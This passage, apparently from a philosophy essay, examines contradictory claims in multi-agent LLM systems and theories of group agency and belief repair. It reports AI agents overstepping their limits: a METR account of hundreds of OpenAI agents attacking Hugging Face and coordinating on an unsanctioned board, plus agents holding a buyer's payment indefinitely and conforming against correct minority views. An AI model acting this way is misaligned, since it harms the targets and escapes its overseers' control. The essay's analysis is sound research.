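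Claims also go out of date. The purchasing system's store may contain an approval that expired in June and a rejection from July, and both will look current unless the entries are dated and the subagents check the dates. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents act on expired approvals.

Summaries can create a contradiction by dropping the qualifications that made two claims compatible. "The finances are sound if the parent company renews its guarantee" is consistent with "the finances are unsound without the guarantee". If the coordinator shortens these to "the finances are sound" and "the finances are unsound", the store will contain a contradiction. Even if each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a qualification, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five summaries in a row. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents delegating work similarly dropped, narrowed or widened limits such as price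 ceilings and approval requirements.

A subagent may also see only one side of a conflict already in the store. Large stores need a search program to pick out a few entries for each task. Suppose 20 entries concern one supplier, two of them contradict each other, and the program picks five at random. The chance that it picks both is 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5%, while the chance that it picks exactly one is about 39%. The subagent is over seven times as likely to see only one side of the conflict as to see both. Real search programs look for entries that resemble the task, so they should return both entries more often than this, though perhaps not if the two use different words.

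### Active and dormant claims

Cherniak's distinction between active and dormant beliefs helps to sort these cases. Claims in a subagent's context window count as active, and claims in the store that no subagent has retrieved count as dormant. This is only an analogy, and the studies discussed here don't use it.

Two conflicting entries that nobody has read for months are dormant and affect no decisions. If a subagent has both "the finances are sound" and "the finances are not sound" in its context and relies on one without comment, it has less excuse than a subagent that retrieved only one of them.

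The analogy fails because a person has one active memory, whereas the purchasing system runs four processes at once, each with its own context. If one subagent relies on the claim that the finances are sound while another relies on the claim that they aren't, both claims are active, but in separate contexts. A subagent can notice the contradiction only if both claims reach its own context. Adding subagents lets the system use more claims at once without making it more likely that two conflicting claims will appear in the same context.

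Context windows are also far larger than human active memory. A subagent with thousands of claims in its context may still overlook a conflict between two of them.

### Choosing between an old fact and a new one

One task in MemoryAgentBench (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) directly tests how a single agent handles contradictory facts. The agent receives a long list of facts in instalments. Some later facts contradict earlier ones, and the agent is told to prefer the later version. Some questions depend on one fact, while others require a chain of them, such as where a certain person's spouse died. To answer a chained question correctly, the agent must use the current version of every fact in the chain. If it picked the right version 80% of the time, independently for each fact, it would get two right 64% of the time and three right 51% of the time.

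On the longest lists, every system in the original tests scored in single digits on the chained questions, though most did much better on questions about one fact. A reasoning model answered most chained questions correctly when the list was short, which suggests that the agents could follow the rule about later facts but struggled to apply it to a long list. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do far better.

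A wrong answer on this test doesn't show that an agent holds contradictory beliefs, because an agent that always used the old version of a fact would be out of date but consistent. The danger for a collective is that one subagent will use the old version and another the new one.

### Failures between agents

Studies of whole systems have usually started from tasks that went wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. They examined 150 records closely and derived 14 kinds of failure. Annotators applying these categories had an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 records. Six of the 14 categories concern how agents work together, and they account for about 32% of the failures.

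| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its reasoning | 13% |
| The agents drift away from the task | 7% |
| An agent doesn't ask for information that it needs | 7% |
| The conversation restarts and loses its progress | 2% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 2% |
| An agent withholds information that another needs | 1% |

None of the 14 categories is contradiction between agents. The largest of these six is a mismatch within a single agent, similar to the one in models that bet against their own forecasts. Ignored input and withheld information are probably the most likely to leave two agents with conflicting claims, and together they make up less than 3% of the failures. But contradictions could also have caused failures in other categories, such as inadequate checking of results. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show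 how many runs contained a contradiction. Successful runs may have contained some too.

The models in these records were mostly from the GPT-4 series, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark based on these failures, starts from the observation that agents often fail to combine what each of them knows even when their messages get through. They resemble Cherniak's Jones, who didn't put his two proofs together, except that the pieces they fail to combine may be in different agents' contexts.

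Shekkizhar and colleagues come closer to documenting contradictions. One of their 20 kinds of failure is agents filing records that disagree when they should match. In a security task, for example, an agent named the right computer in its written account of an attack but entered a different one in the field that specified which computer to isolate. They also found that a fact one agent told another could be missing from the second agent's record.

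Agents sometimes noticed a conflict and did nothing useful about it. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim to be out of stock for 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list showing units available, but it gave up on the purchase. An agent holding a buyer's payment to a seller recorded two conflicting tracking numbers and kept the money indefinitely, when it should have refunded the buyer. These agents made no effort to restore coherence after noticing the conflict, which is worse by Ganapini's test for belief than never noticing it.

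Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others accepted this and stopped trying. Their claims then agreed only because they all shared the same mistake.

The study is limited evidence about collectives for two reasons. Shekkizhar and colleagues report which failures occur but not how often, so their study gives no rate of contradiction. The agents also acted for different people or organisations, and a disagreement between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent does not necessarily mean that a collective has contradicted itself. However, the people or organisations had aligned interests in 374 of the 488 scenarios, and in those the agents were more like members of one team.

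Matching records don't guarantee that agents are pursuing their goals well, either. In 73 of 175 valid contract agreements, both sides filed the same terms but missed a deal that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

### Agreement through interaction

Agents that talk to each other can also end up with fewer contradictions than they started with, though not always for good reasons. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simple game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round, two agents chosen at random from a group each pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents can remember their last five rounds, and the game continues until the group settles on a word or time runs out.

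An agent with this memory can be in any of 1,365 states. For each state, Flint and colleagues worked out how likely a model was to choose each word. This let them simulate very large groups without running the model every time. They checked that the simulations closely matched groups of real models. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and a Qwen model on 11 pairs of words.

The group's choice often differed from what its members would have chosen alone. The four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Group size also mattered when members had no clear initial preference. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs in the smallest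 groups shown and in nearly all runs in the largest.

Large groups were usually easier to predict than small ones. Early luck could decide the result in a small group, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. Flint and colleagues found that this size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Exceptions included large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", which often failed to agree.

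These results bear on Moen's argument that individuals explain everything a group does. An observer who knew only each agent's initial preference would often predict the wrong word. One who also knew how each agent would respond to every possible history could predict the group's behaviour without mentioning a group agent, as the simulations do. Moen could accept both points. The experiment shows that members' opinions often don't predict what the group will do unless we also know how the members influence each other.

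An agent that switches words in this game has adapted to its partners rather than changed a belief, since neither word is true or false. It is more worrying when a group reaches agreement on a matter of fact in the same way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely agents were to adopt an opinion given how many others held it, in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or became slightly stronger, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the agents' criticism of each other suppressed a correct minority view.

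Suppose one subagent in the purchasing system finds evidence of hidden debts, sees that the other two consider the finances sound, and changes its report to match. The store is now consistent, but it has lost the only sign that something was wrong. A low rate of contradiction could mean that subagents share their evidence well or that they copy each other, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

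### Does the group behave as a whole?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured whether groups of agents act as integrated wholes, but not whether their claims conflict. In the experiment, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

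The agents can't always succeed by thinking alike. If their guesses must add up to 83 and all ten guess 8, the sum is 80. If they all move to 9, the sum is 90, and they can alternate between 8 and 9 forever. To reach 83, some must guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

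One of his measures compares the whole group with its parts. Let V be the group's error (the sum minus the target), and let X₁ to X₁₀ be the members' guesses, adjusted for the size of the target. Mutual information, written I, is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The measure is

I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)].

A positive value means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of the members' separate contributions does. After correcting for bias in the estimates, Riedl found positive values in all three conditions. Only about 3.5% of groups gave a significant result individually, no more than expected by chance, so this evidence depends on pooling the groups.

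Riedl also measured how much the guesses of three agents together reveal about the group's next error. The amount was close to zero with the rules alone and with personas, but clearly positive when agents also thought about each other. He interprets this as a change from a loose collection of agents to a stable group working towards its goal. Yet the three conditions had similar success rates, so the more integrated groups weren't clearly better at the task.

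Riedl's groups could lack integration without contradicting themselves. In the first condition, each agent made a reasonable guess given what it knew, and none asserted anything that another denied. A group can therefore fail to act as one agent because its members don't adjust to each other, even if everything they write is consistent.

### When one agent is a good summary of many

A more direct test of agency comes from Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Like Dennett, they count a group as an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does. They make this precise by comparing two causal models, which are mathematical descriptions of what affects what:

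1. The detailed model contains every member and describes how each one's decisions depend on its circumstances.
2. The simple model has one decision-maker in place of the group, with a goal of its own.
3. A translation links the two, so that a change to the members, such as a tax that alters what they want, corresponds to a change in the single agent's goal.
4. The simple model is a faithful summary if both models give the same probabilities for the outcome after every change that the translation covers.

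In the last step, the one-agent description must match what the group has already done and also predict what happens next if an observer changes something in the system. Cherniak similarly required a believer's actions to be appropriate in circumstances that haven't arisen. A separate condition excludes empty descriptions, since anything can be described as an agent that doesn't care what happens.

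Their simplest example is a learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only at accuracy and the actor only at high predictions, so neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single reward-maximising agent is nevertheless a faithful summary of the two together.

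Subagents that share a goal don't always behave as a single agent would. Suppose two subagents score one point if both use an old file format, two if both use a new one, and nothing if their formats differ. If both are using the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent in control of both choices would pick the new format. The one-agent model therefore leaves out something the pair may well do, even though they have the same goal and no contradictory beliefs. If each subagent instead chose on the assumption that the other would respond sensibly, the one-agent model would be accurate.

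### Degrees of collective agency

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the one-agent description fits under different voting rules, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country chooses how much to pollute. If a country's pollution is q and the world total is Q, each of its citizens gets a benefit of

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The simulation then lowers the value that citizens place on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and recalculates every country's choice. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to describe each country as a single agent with a formula of the same form. The researchers tested it on 500 more changes.

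They compared three rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting worthwhile, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen picked at random decides for everyone. The baseline in the table always predicts what the country would have done without the change or, for random dictators, the average of what it would have done.

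| Rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the one-agent model is exactly right in theory. Adding up the citizens' formulas gives Aq − Bq² − DQ², where A, B and D are the sums of their individual values, so the country wants what one very large citizen would want. The missing 5% must therefore come from errors in learning the description. The gap of a few points between this rule and median voting may be due as much to the learning method as to the countries.

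The random dictator result is more informative. Every decision is a sensible choice by some citizen, but nobody can tell in advance whose choice it will be. The purchasing system has a similar problem if its store contains two conflicting entries and each subagent retrieves one at random. Each decision is reasonable given the entry retrieved, but the system doesn't respond to evidence as a single agent would.

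Such conflicts could lower the score, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose new accounts arrive for 100 suppliers and should reverse the system's decision on every one. For some suppliers, the old accounts remain in the store, and the system is equally likely to use either version. An observer who treats the system as one well-informed agent predicts 100 reversals, while the baseline predicts none.

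| Suppliers with both versions in the store | Wrong predictions, one agent | Wrong predictions, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 95 | 95% |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 67% |
| 80 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The score falls smoothly, and the table shows no point where the system stops being an agent. Anyone who wants a global threshold has to choose one, perhaps based on why they want to describe the system as an agent. A company might accept a score of 67% when forecasting how many orders its system will place, but a supplier deciding whether to rely on a promise probably wouldn't.

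An overall score also hides local failures. With ten affected suppliers, the score is still 95%, but for those ten alone it is zero. The system has no usable belief about their finances, though it is perfectly predictable about the other 90. Calculating the score separately for each subject would reveal these failures and make it possible to apply a local threshold.

The score has weaknesses as a measure of agency. It depends on which changes the researchers try, how good the baseline is, and what kinds of goal they allow the single agent to have. It also doesn't show why a description fails. A system that ignored its store and made every decision at random would score as badly as one whose store was full of contradictions. Jørgensen and colleagues did not test the score on language models, which they suggest as a later application.

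### When only some of the members take part

When we describe a system as one agent, it isn't always clear which members to include. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board they weren't supposed to have.

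About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so saying that "the system" attacked leaves out the other 500 or so. Their absence doesn't make the system contradictory, since most employees of a company take no part in any given project. The 700 might have formed a group agent that the others never joined, or all 1,200 might have formed one in which some members had other work. The attackers might also have been separate agents doing similar things, like List's workers on strike. The number of participants isn't enough to tell which of these is right. It would help to know what the attackers did when their plans conflicted, and whether the remaining agents would have taken over if some attackers had stopped.

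### The missing measurement

None of these studies connects a measured rate of contradiction with a loss of predictable, goal-directed behaviour. Cemri and colleagues count failures but have no category for contradictions between agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe contradictions but don't report how often they occur. Riedl measures integration, and Jørgensen and colleagues measure how well a group can be described as one agent. The groups in these last two studies chose numbers and pollution levels, and didn't store claims that could conflict.

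To fill this gap, researchers would have to put a known number of conflicting claims into the stores of otherwise identical systems, vary which decisions depended on those claims, and measure how much worse a one-agent description predicted what each system did. A correlation between contradictions and unpredictable behavior wouldn't show that the contradictions cause the unpredictability, because long, difficult tasks are likely to produce more contradictions and also to make agents lose track of their goals.

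## Who has to repair the inconsistencies?

Who has to remove the contradictions that build up in a shared store can be two questions. The first is whose repairs help make the system something that has beliefs and goals. Cherniak requires a believer to eliminate some of its inconsistencies, so it matters whether the system does this itself or an engineer does it from outside. The second is who has a duty to make the repairs, and who is to blame if nobody does.

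Those with a duty to repair inconsistencies may not be those whose repairs could help show that the system has beliefs. Suppose the purchasing system pays an insolvent supplier in advance because its store contains both "the finances are sound" and "the finances are not sound". The company's managers may have a duty to correct the store, but their correction wouldn't show that the system has beliefs. A checking program inside the system might remove thousands of contradictions as part of the system's own working, but it would make little sense to blame the program for missing one.

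### Why members need to see the group's commitments

A subagent in the purchasing system that re-examined its own judgments would find nothing to correct, because the conflict exists only in the combined record. Pettit's answer to the discursive dilemma is therefore that a group facing connected questions needs system-level feedback, meaning information available to its members about what the group as a whole is already committed to.

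A group could do without feedback if it let earlier judgments determine later ones. Pettit objects that the group then couldn't give up an earlier judgment even when doing so was the sensible response.

Pettit also distinguishes being rational from reasoning. A simple creature, such as his table-top robot, is rational only because of how it is built, and can do nothing to become more rational. A person can ask whether two of her beliefs conflict, which requires a belief about her beliefs, and then act on the answer. He calls this reasoning, and thinks a group needs to do it to be reliably rational.

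### The straw-vote procedure

His main proposal for how a group could reason is a series of provisional votes, which Szigeti quotes in full. It has ten steps:

1. The group takes a majority vote on each question as it comes up and keeps a record of the results.
2. It checks each new result against the record.
3. If they conflict, it treats the new judgment and the old ones that clash with it as candidates for reversal.
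4. It identifies the judgments involved and considers how to resolve the conflict.
5. It votes on which judgment it would be best to revise.
6. It votes again on the proposition it has picked.
7. If the vote reverses the earlier judgment, the new verdict stands.
8. If not, the group goes back to step 3.
9. If there seems to be no prospect of success, the group tries to quarantine the inconsistency, along with the decisions it would affect, so that it causes no trouble elsewhere.
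10. If the group can't do that, perhaps because those decisions are central to its aims, it admits defeat on the questions and may even disband.

Suppose the purchasing system follows these steps for its disputed supplier. The subagents accept all three tests and the approval rule, then vote unanimously against approval, and the coordinator finds the conflict. At step 5, each subagent names the one judgment in the record that it thinks is false.

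| Judgment in the record | Votes to revise it | Result of a second vote |
|---|---|---|
| The finances are sound | 1 | Upheld, 2 to 1 |
| The security is adequate | 1 | Upheld, 2 to 1 |
| The deliveries are reliable | 1 | Upheld, 2 to 1 |
| The approval rule is in force | 0 | Upheld, 3 to 0 |
| The company should not approve | 0 | Upheld, 3 to 0 |

Step 5 ends in a three-way tie. Whichever way the coordinator breaks it, step 6 repeats a vote the subagents have already taken, so the system loops until it reaches step 9. The procedure can remove the conflict only if a subagent changes its vote.

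A subagent might give way just to make the record consistent. Suppose the supplier fails exactly one test, and the evidence doesn't indicate which. The record then contains one false claim. If a subagent gives way and the system records the deliveries as unreliable, there is a one-third chance that this is right and the record contains no false claims. If it is wrong, which has a two-thirds chance, the record contains two, because the system has marked a good result as bad and still marks a bad one as good. The change therefore raises the expected number of false claims from 1 to 4/3. The system would do better to withdraw all three test results and keep only the rule and the decision, which is correct.

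New evidence is a better reason to change a vote. Suppose the coordinator orders a conclusive check of the deliveries. If they are unreliable, all three subagents accept this and the conflict is over. If they are reliable, the subagent that doubted them now thinks the supplier passes every test and votes to approve, but the other two still outvote it. The coordinator then orders a conclusive check of the security. A bad result explains the vote against approval, while a good one persuades a second subagent to approve, which creates a majority. Two checks are therefore always enough to resolve the conflict, even though the subagents may still disagree about the finances.

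If no such check is possible, the system can quarantine the conflict by stopping every process from using the test results or the verdict for this supplier. The approval rule is also part of the conflict, but the system shouldn't quarantine it, because it needs the rule for every other supplier. Quarantine fails if only this supplier makes a part that the company needs this week, because placing no order then has the same effect as rejecting the supplier. The system has then reached step 10. It should tell someone that it has no answer, but it need not disband.

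### A unit with the last word

Pettit also allows a group to assign repair to one authorised unit that reviews the others' decisions, as the highest court does in a legal system. In the purchasing system, the coordinator could do this by reading all the votes and the evidence behind them, deciding which judgment to give up, and sending the result to the subagents. This would avoid the three-way tie and the repeated votes.

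The risk is that the group's attitudes become those of whoever reviews them. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) explains how Pettit distinguishes his view from one he traces to Thomas Hobbes, on which a group becomes an agent by authorising some members to speak and act for the whole. Pettit calls belief in such group agents redundant, because anything we say about them we could say about individuals instead. If the coordinator could overrule any vote at will, we could explain the system's record from the coordinator's opinions alone. A court has less freedom, because it takes cases that others have already decided and applies laws that it mostly didn't make. The coordinator would be more like a court if it could intervene only when the record was inconsistent and had to give reasons that bound it in later cases.

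### Do groups reason, or only their members?

Szigeti accepts that a group can have beliefs that none of its members has, and that those beliefs can be irrational even when every member is rational. He denies that the group can reason about them. He defines reasoning as something an agent does to maintain or improve the rationality of its own beliefs. He thinks that when a straw vote removes an inconsistency, individuals have done all the reasoning.

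His explanation relies on a distinction between two kinds of reason a person can have. Self-regarding reasons concern her as a private individual, and group-regarding reasons concern how she should work with others towards aims they can only achieve together. Whether she has reason to lift one end of a stretcher depends on whether someone is ready to lift the other, but the reason is still hers. Similarly, a committee member who cares about the committee's aims has a reason to reconsider her vote if she learns that the committee's judgments conflict. The explanation doesn't require the committee to have a reason too.

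Szigeti also argues that a reason belonging only to the group makes no sense. Reasons guide actions, and Pettit agrees that individuals carry out everything a group agent does. A reason for the group can therefore guide action only if it is also a reason for some individual.

This shows that a group's reasons must reach its members. They may still be the group's reasons as well, and Pettit could describe the member who reconsiders her vote as the means by which the group reasons. Szigeti's stronger objection is that this description explains nothing more. If an observer knows that a subagent changed its vote because it saw a delivery log, adding that the system changed its mind explains little. The group-level description explains more when the members have been replaced several times and the record still shapes what the newcomers do.

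Szigeti's view of blame follows from his view of reasoning. Suppose a committee discovers that its judgments conflict. The conflict is harming someone, but no member will change their vote. Szigeti would hold the members individually responsible, either equally or according to how good their reasons for refusing were. If none of them could reasonably have foreseen how their votes would combine, he thinks nobody is to blame, but that people can and should still repair the harm.

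Szigeti and Pettit each accuse the other of leaving a loophole. Pettit says that if nobody could hold companies responsible, people could set one up to do something bad and arrange things so that none of them was fully to blame. Szigeti replies that we should blame the people who set it up for that purpose, and that blaming the group lets individuals hide behind it. His reply works well against deliberate schemes but is less helpful with the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which nobody had planned.

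### Can a group make itself into an agent?

Townsend raises a different problem for Pettit, who holds that people can become a group agent by starting to reason as a group. If only an agent can reason, the group would have to be an agent before it could become one.

Townsend first asks why a collection of people who aren't yet an agent should care about inconsistency. A television station asks three viewers whether diving should replace one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want diving to replace one of them, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The pattern looks like the discursive dilemma, but nothing has gone wrong among the viewers, because each majority is a different pair of people and no single agent holds all three preferences.

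A panel of judges differs from the viewers because its members share a purpose. Each wants the court to give workable verdicts, so each has her own reason to keep the court's judgments consistent. Townsend accepts that Pettit can explain this pressure towards consistency without assuming that the court is already an agent.

Townsend doesn't accept Pettit's view that the members respond to that pressure by acting together to set up procedures such as the straw vote. He thinks that taking part in group reasoning means becoming part of the machinery of a larger agent, and that nobody can intend to do that as an action of her own. He compares this to hoping to discover by accident that one's partner is unfaithful. A person can wish for this but can't intend it, because if he took any step to bring the discovery about, it wouldn't be accidental.

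The comparison isn't convincing. A deliberate step rules out an accident by definition, but a committee member who votes to drop a policy because it conflicts with two others acts knowingly and on purpose. She can intend to serve the group's consistency just as she can intend to follow any other rule. Townsend has a stronger case against procedures that a group must first decide to adopt. If a group must choose the order of its questions, and that choice depends on other questions, it seems to need a procedure for choosing its procedure. Szigeti raises the same objection to Tollefsen's suggestion that groups choose to decide by premises. An individual could stop the regress by imposing the procedure, but then the group wouldn't have chosen it.

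Townsend tentatively suggests that other people help to make a group an agent by treating it as one. Similarly, some philosophers think individuals become trustworthy partly by being trusted. If suppliers complain to the purchasing system and expect it to stand by its answers, its subagents and managers come under pressure to make those answers consistent.

How to start is a much less serious problem for a program. Before the system makes its first judgment, developers can write the code that detects and resolves conflicts, so no group has to create itself by reasoning. But this raises a new doubt about whether the repairs belong to the system or to its developers.

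### Does a group have a reason to be consistent?

Some philosophers think that being rational is just responding correctly to one's reasons for each belief. On this view, consistency needs no separate justification, because someone who believed exactly what her evidence supported would be consistent anyway. In *Reasons and Rationality*, Buchak and Pettit (2015) argue that groups are a counterexample. In a discursive dilemma, most members support each of the group's judgments, but the judgments still conflict. Buchak and Pettit think this makes the view unworkable for groups and casts doubt on it for individuals too.

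*Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* replies that a group's beliefs should depend on the group's evidence, not on its members' beliefs. The purchasing system would then assess what all its documents together show about a supplier, instead of counting how many subagents believe each claim.

Pooling the evidence helps but may not remove the conflict. Suppose each test is equally likely to be passed or failed before anyone looks, the three tests are independent, and each subagent's report on a test has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each test has two favourable reports and one unfavourable. The unfavourable report cancels out one of the favourable ones, so the supplier has a 70% chance of having passed any given test, but a chance of only 0.7³, or about 34%, of having passed all three.

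These probabilities are coherent. But if the system stores every claim that is more likely than not as true, it will record that the supplier passes each test and also that it fails at least one. The conflict now comes from turning probabilities into yes-or-no claims, as in the preface paradox. Storing only claims with a probability above 75% would leave all four questions open, since the chance that the supplier fails at least one test is only 66%.

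So the system may have responded correctly to its evidence on every question and still have a reason to change its record, because of how it uses its claims. One process might order parts because each test result looks favourable, while another cancels the contract because the overall verdict looks unfavourable. If the system based both decisions on the probabilities, there would be much less to repair.

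### How programs repair their records

In the 1970s, computer scientists began building programs that repair their own records. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each claim with the reasons for it. A reason can depend on some claims being accepted and others not being accepted. For example, the purchasing system might accept that a supplier's finances are sound because it has an auditor's report and no evidence that the report is a forgery. It might then offer to pay in advance because the finances are sound.

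When such a program finds a contradiction, it follows the stored reasons back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them, along with everything that depended only on that assumption. If the report is found to be a forgery, the program withdraws the claim that the finances are sound and the offer to pay in advance. A store that kept claims without reasons could delete the claim about the finances and leave the offer in place. The program also keeps withdrawn claims on file so that it can restore them if the report turns out to be genuine.

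Tracing the reasons back shows which assumptions could be at fault, but not which one is. For the disputed supplier, the program would reach three equally good reports from three subagents and would need another rule to pick one.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, set out conditions that any sensible change of belief should satisfy. The theory is known as AGM after their initials. To revise a set of beliefs K by a new claim s, one first gives up enough of K that it no longer implies not-s, and then adds s:

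K ∗ s = (K ÷ not-s) + s.

Here ÷ stands for giving up a claim and + for adding one. Revision always adds the new claim, and the result is consistent unless the new claim contradicts itself. If the new claim doesn't conflict with anything in K, no existing claim is lost. AGM assumes that K contains all of its own consequences, which no actual system's beliefs do, but later logicians adapted it to finite lists of stored claims.

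Suppose the system's list contains p, q, r and the approval rule, and the new claim is not-a. The list implies a, so the system must give up at least one of those four claims to accept not-a consistently, and any one is enough. Logic alone doesn't determine which, so AGM uses a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each claim, and the agent gives up the ones it holds least firmly. A developer who writes that audited accounts outrank delivery records has decided in advance how the system will repair every conflict between them.

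Always accepting the new claim is also risky when many processes write to the same store, because a mistaken report that arrived after a correct one would displace it. Some later theories therefore let the agent reject the new claim.

Researchers have since applied similar methods to language models. *Language Models with Rationality* (Nora Kassner, Oyvind Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) adds a layer on top of a model without changing the model. For each possible answer to a question, the layer prompts the model for statements that would support the answer, then for statements that would support those. It also prompts the model for its confidence in each statement and its negation, and links the statements by the inferences between them. A separate program then finds the set of changes that best reconciles the statements at the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for reversing a statement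 is larger if the model is more confident in it.

Suppose the penalties for reversing each claim about the disputed supplier are 90 for its finances, 80 for its security, 55 for its deliveries, 95 for the decision against it and 98 for the rule. Reversing any one of the five would restore consistency, so the program reverses the claim about deliveries, which has the lowest penalty. In Kassner and colleagues' tests, the layer made the models' beliefs more consistent by 8 to 11 percentage points without making their answers less accurate overall, or much more accurate. This fits the earlier example of a repair that made a record consistent but no closer to the truth. The models tested were small by current standards.

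More recent agent memory systems usually leave the decision to a language model. Mem0, which Prateek Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025, retrieves the stored memories most similar to each new fact and has a model choose whether to add the fact, update a memory, delete one or do nothing. Zep, which Preston Rasmussen and colleagues described the same year, keeps old claims but records when each was true. If a new claim contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as expired from the time the new one became true. This works when a supplier was solvent until June and then failed, but not when two auditors disagree about the same month, because neither claim has expired.

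Searching for similar memories also works poorly for finding tacit conflicts. The five claims about the disputed supplier conflict only when taken together, and a delivery record may not be similar enough to a rule about approvals for a search to return both. Checking every group of claims is impractical, since a store of 1,000 claims has about 500,000 pairs but about 8 trillion groups of five. A program needs some record of which claims bear on each other, like the one Doyle's program kept. Mem0 makes explicit updates, but it was still among the systems that did badly on the chained questions in MemoryAgentBench.

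A system can check for conflicts when it stores a claim or when it is about to act on one. Checking at storage stops a mistake from spreading, but much of the work is spent on claims nobody will use. Checking before each action concentrates on the claims in use, where Cherniak expects more of a believer. The purchasing system would then send an order for parts only if the claims supporting it were consistent with each other and with the other claims known to bear on that supplier. It would probably need both checks, because a subagent may infer several more claims from a false one long before anyone acts on it.

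### Whose repair is it?

The purchasing system, the people who run it and the people who use it could all repair inconsistencies, but they differ in what they can see and what they can change.

| Who repairs | What they can see | What they can change | Is the repair the system's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | Its own context and the entries it retrieves | Its own reports, and perhaps its own entries | Yes, if other processes then rely on the correction |
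| Coordinator | All the reports and votes, and which tasks depend on them | The record, and which subagent checks what | Yes |
| Program that checks the store | Every entry, but often not the documents behind it | Whether an entry counts as accepted, withdrawn or disputed | Yes, if it runs routinely and other processes respect the result |
| Operator or developer | Potentially everything, including facts outside the system | Entries, rules, code and models | Usually not, if they edit entries by hand |
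| User | The answers they receive, and what they know themselves | Usually only their own conversation | Their complaint isn't, but the system's response to it may be |

No part of the system can repair every inconsistency alone. The checking program can find a conflict between two entries that no subagent has read together, but it can't call a supplier or judge whether a balance sheet looks forged. A subagent can examine the balance sheet but may never learn that another entry contradicts it. The coordinator is in the best position to connect them, by sending each conflict the program finds to a subagent that can investigate it.

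The last column depends on Pettit's point that a puppet is not an agent, however sensible its movements look, because someone outside it controls it. In *How to Tell If a Group Is an Agent* (2014), he holds that a group agent isn't a front for individual agents, and that its members must give it an identity and integrity of its own. If an engineer read the purchasing system's store every evening and corrected each contradiction by hand, the store's consistency would come from the engineer's own consistency. Anyone predicting tomorrow's orders would need to know what the engineer believed.

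An outsider can help repair the system without making it a puppet. Suppose the engineer tells the system that a balance sheet is a forgery, and the system withdraws the claims that depended on it, cancels the advance payment and reopens the assessment. She has supplied evidence, as an accountant does for a client, and the system has worked out how to respond. If she instead overwrites the entry and changes the payment herself, she has worked out the response for it.

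Whether a system makes its own repairs depends on where control lies once it is running, and it doesn't matter much that developers wrote the code for them. People didn't design their own capacity to notice contradictions either, and Pettit's robot is an agent even though someone else built it. A company could test this by having its engineers leave the store alone for a month. If the system kept resolving most of its conflicts, the earlier repairs were largely its own. If contradictions piled up and its orders became erratic, the engineers had been keeping it consistent.

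### When the members are programs

Szigeti defines groups as made up of human beings, so he makes no claim about language models. But his reasons for denying that groups reason depend on what the members are like, so they are still worth testing on language models.

His argument that a group's reasons must also be reasons for individuals assumes that the members are agents who can act on reasons. If the subagents are agents too, the argument applies to them fairly well. A subagent that rechecks the deliveries after learning of a conflict is responding to something like a group-regarding reason, and an observer may not need to add that the whole system reasoned. The argument fails if the subagents have no beliefs or goals, because no individual in the system could then have the reasons. In that case, if anything in the purchasing system is reasoning, it must be the whole system.

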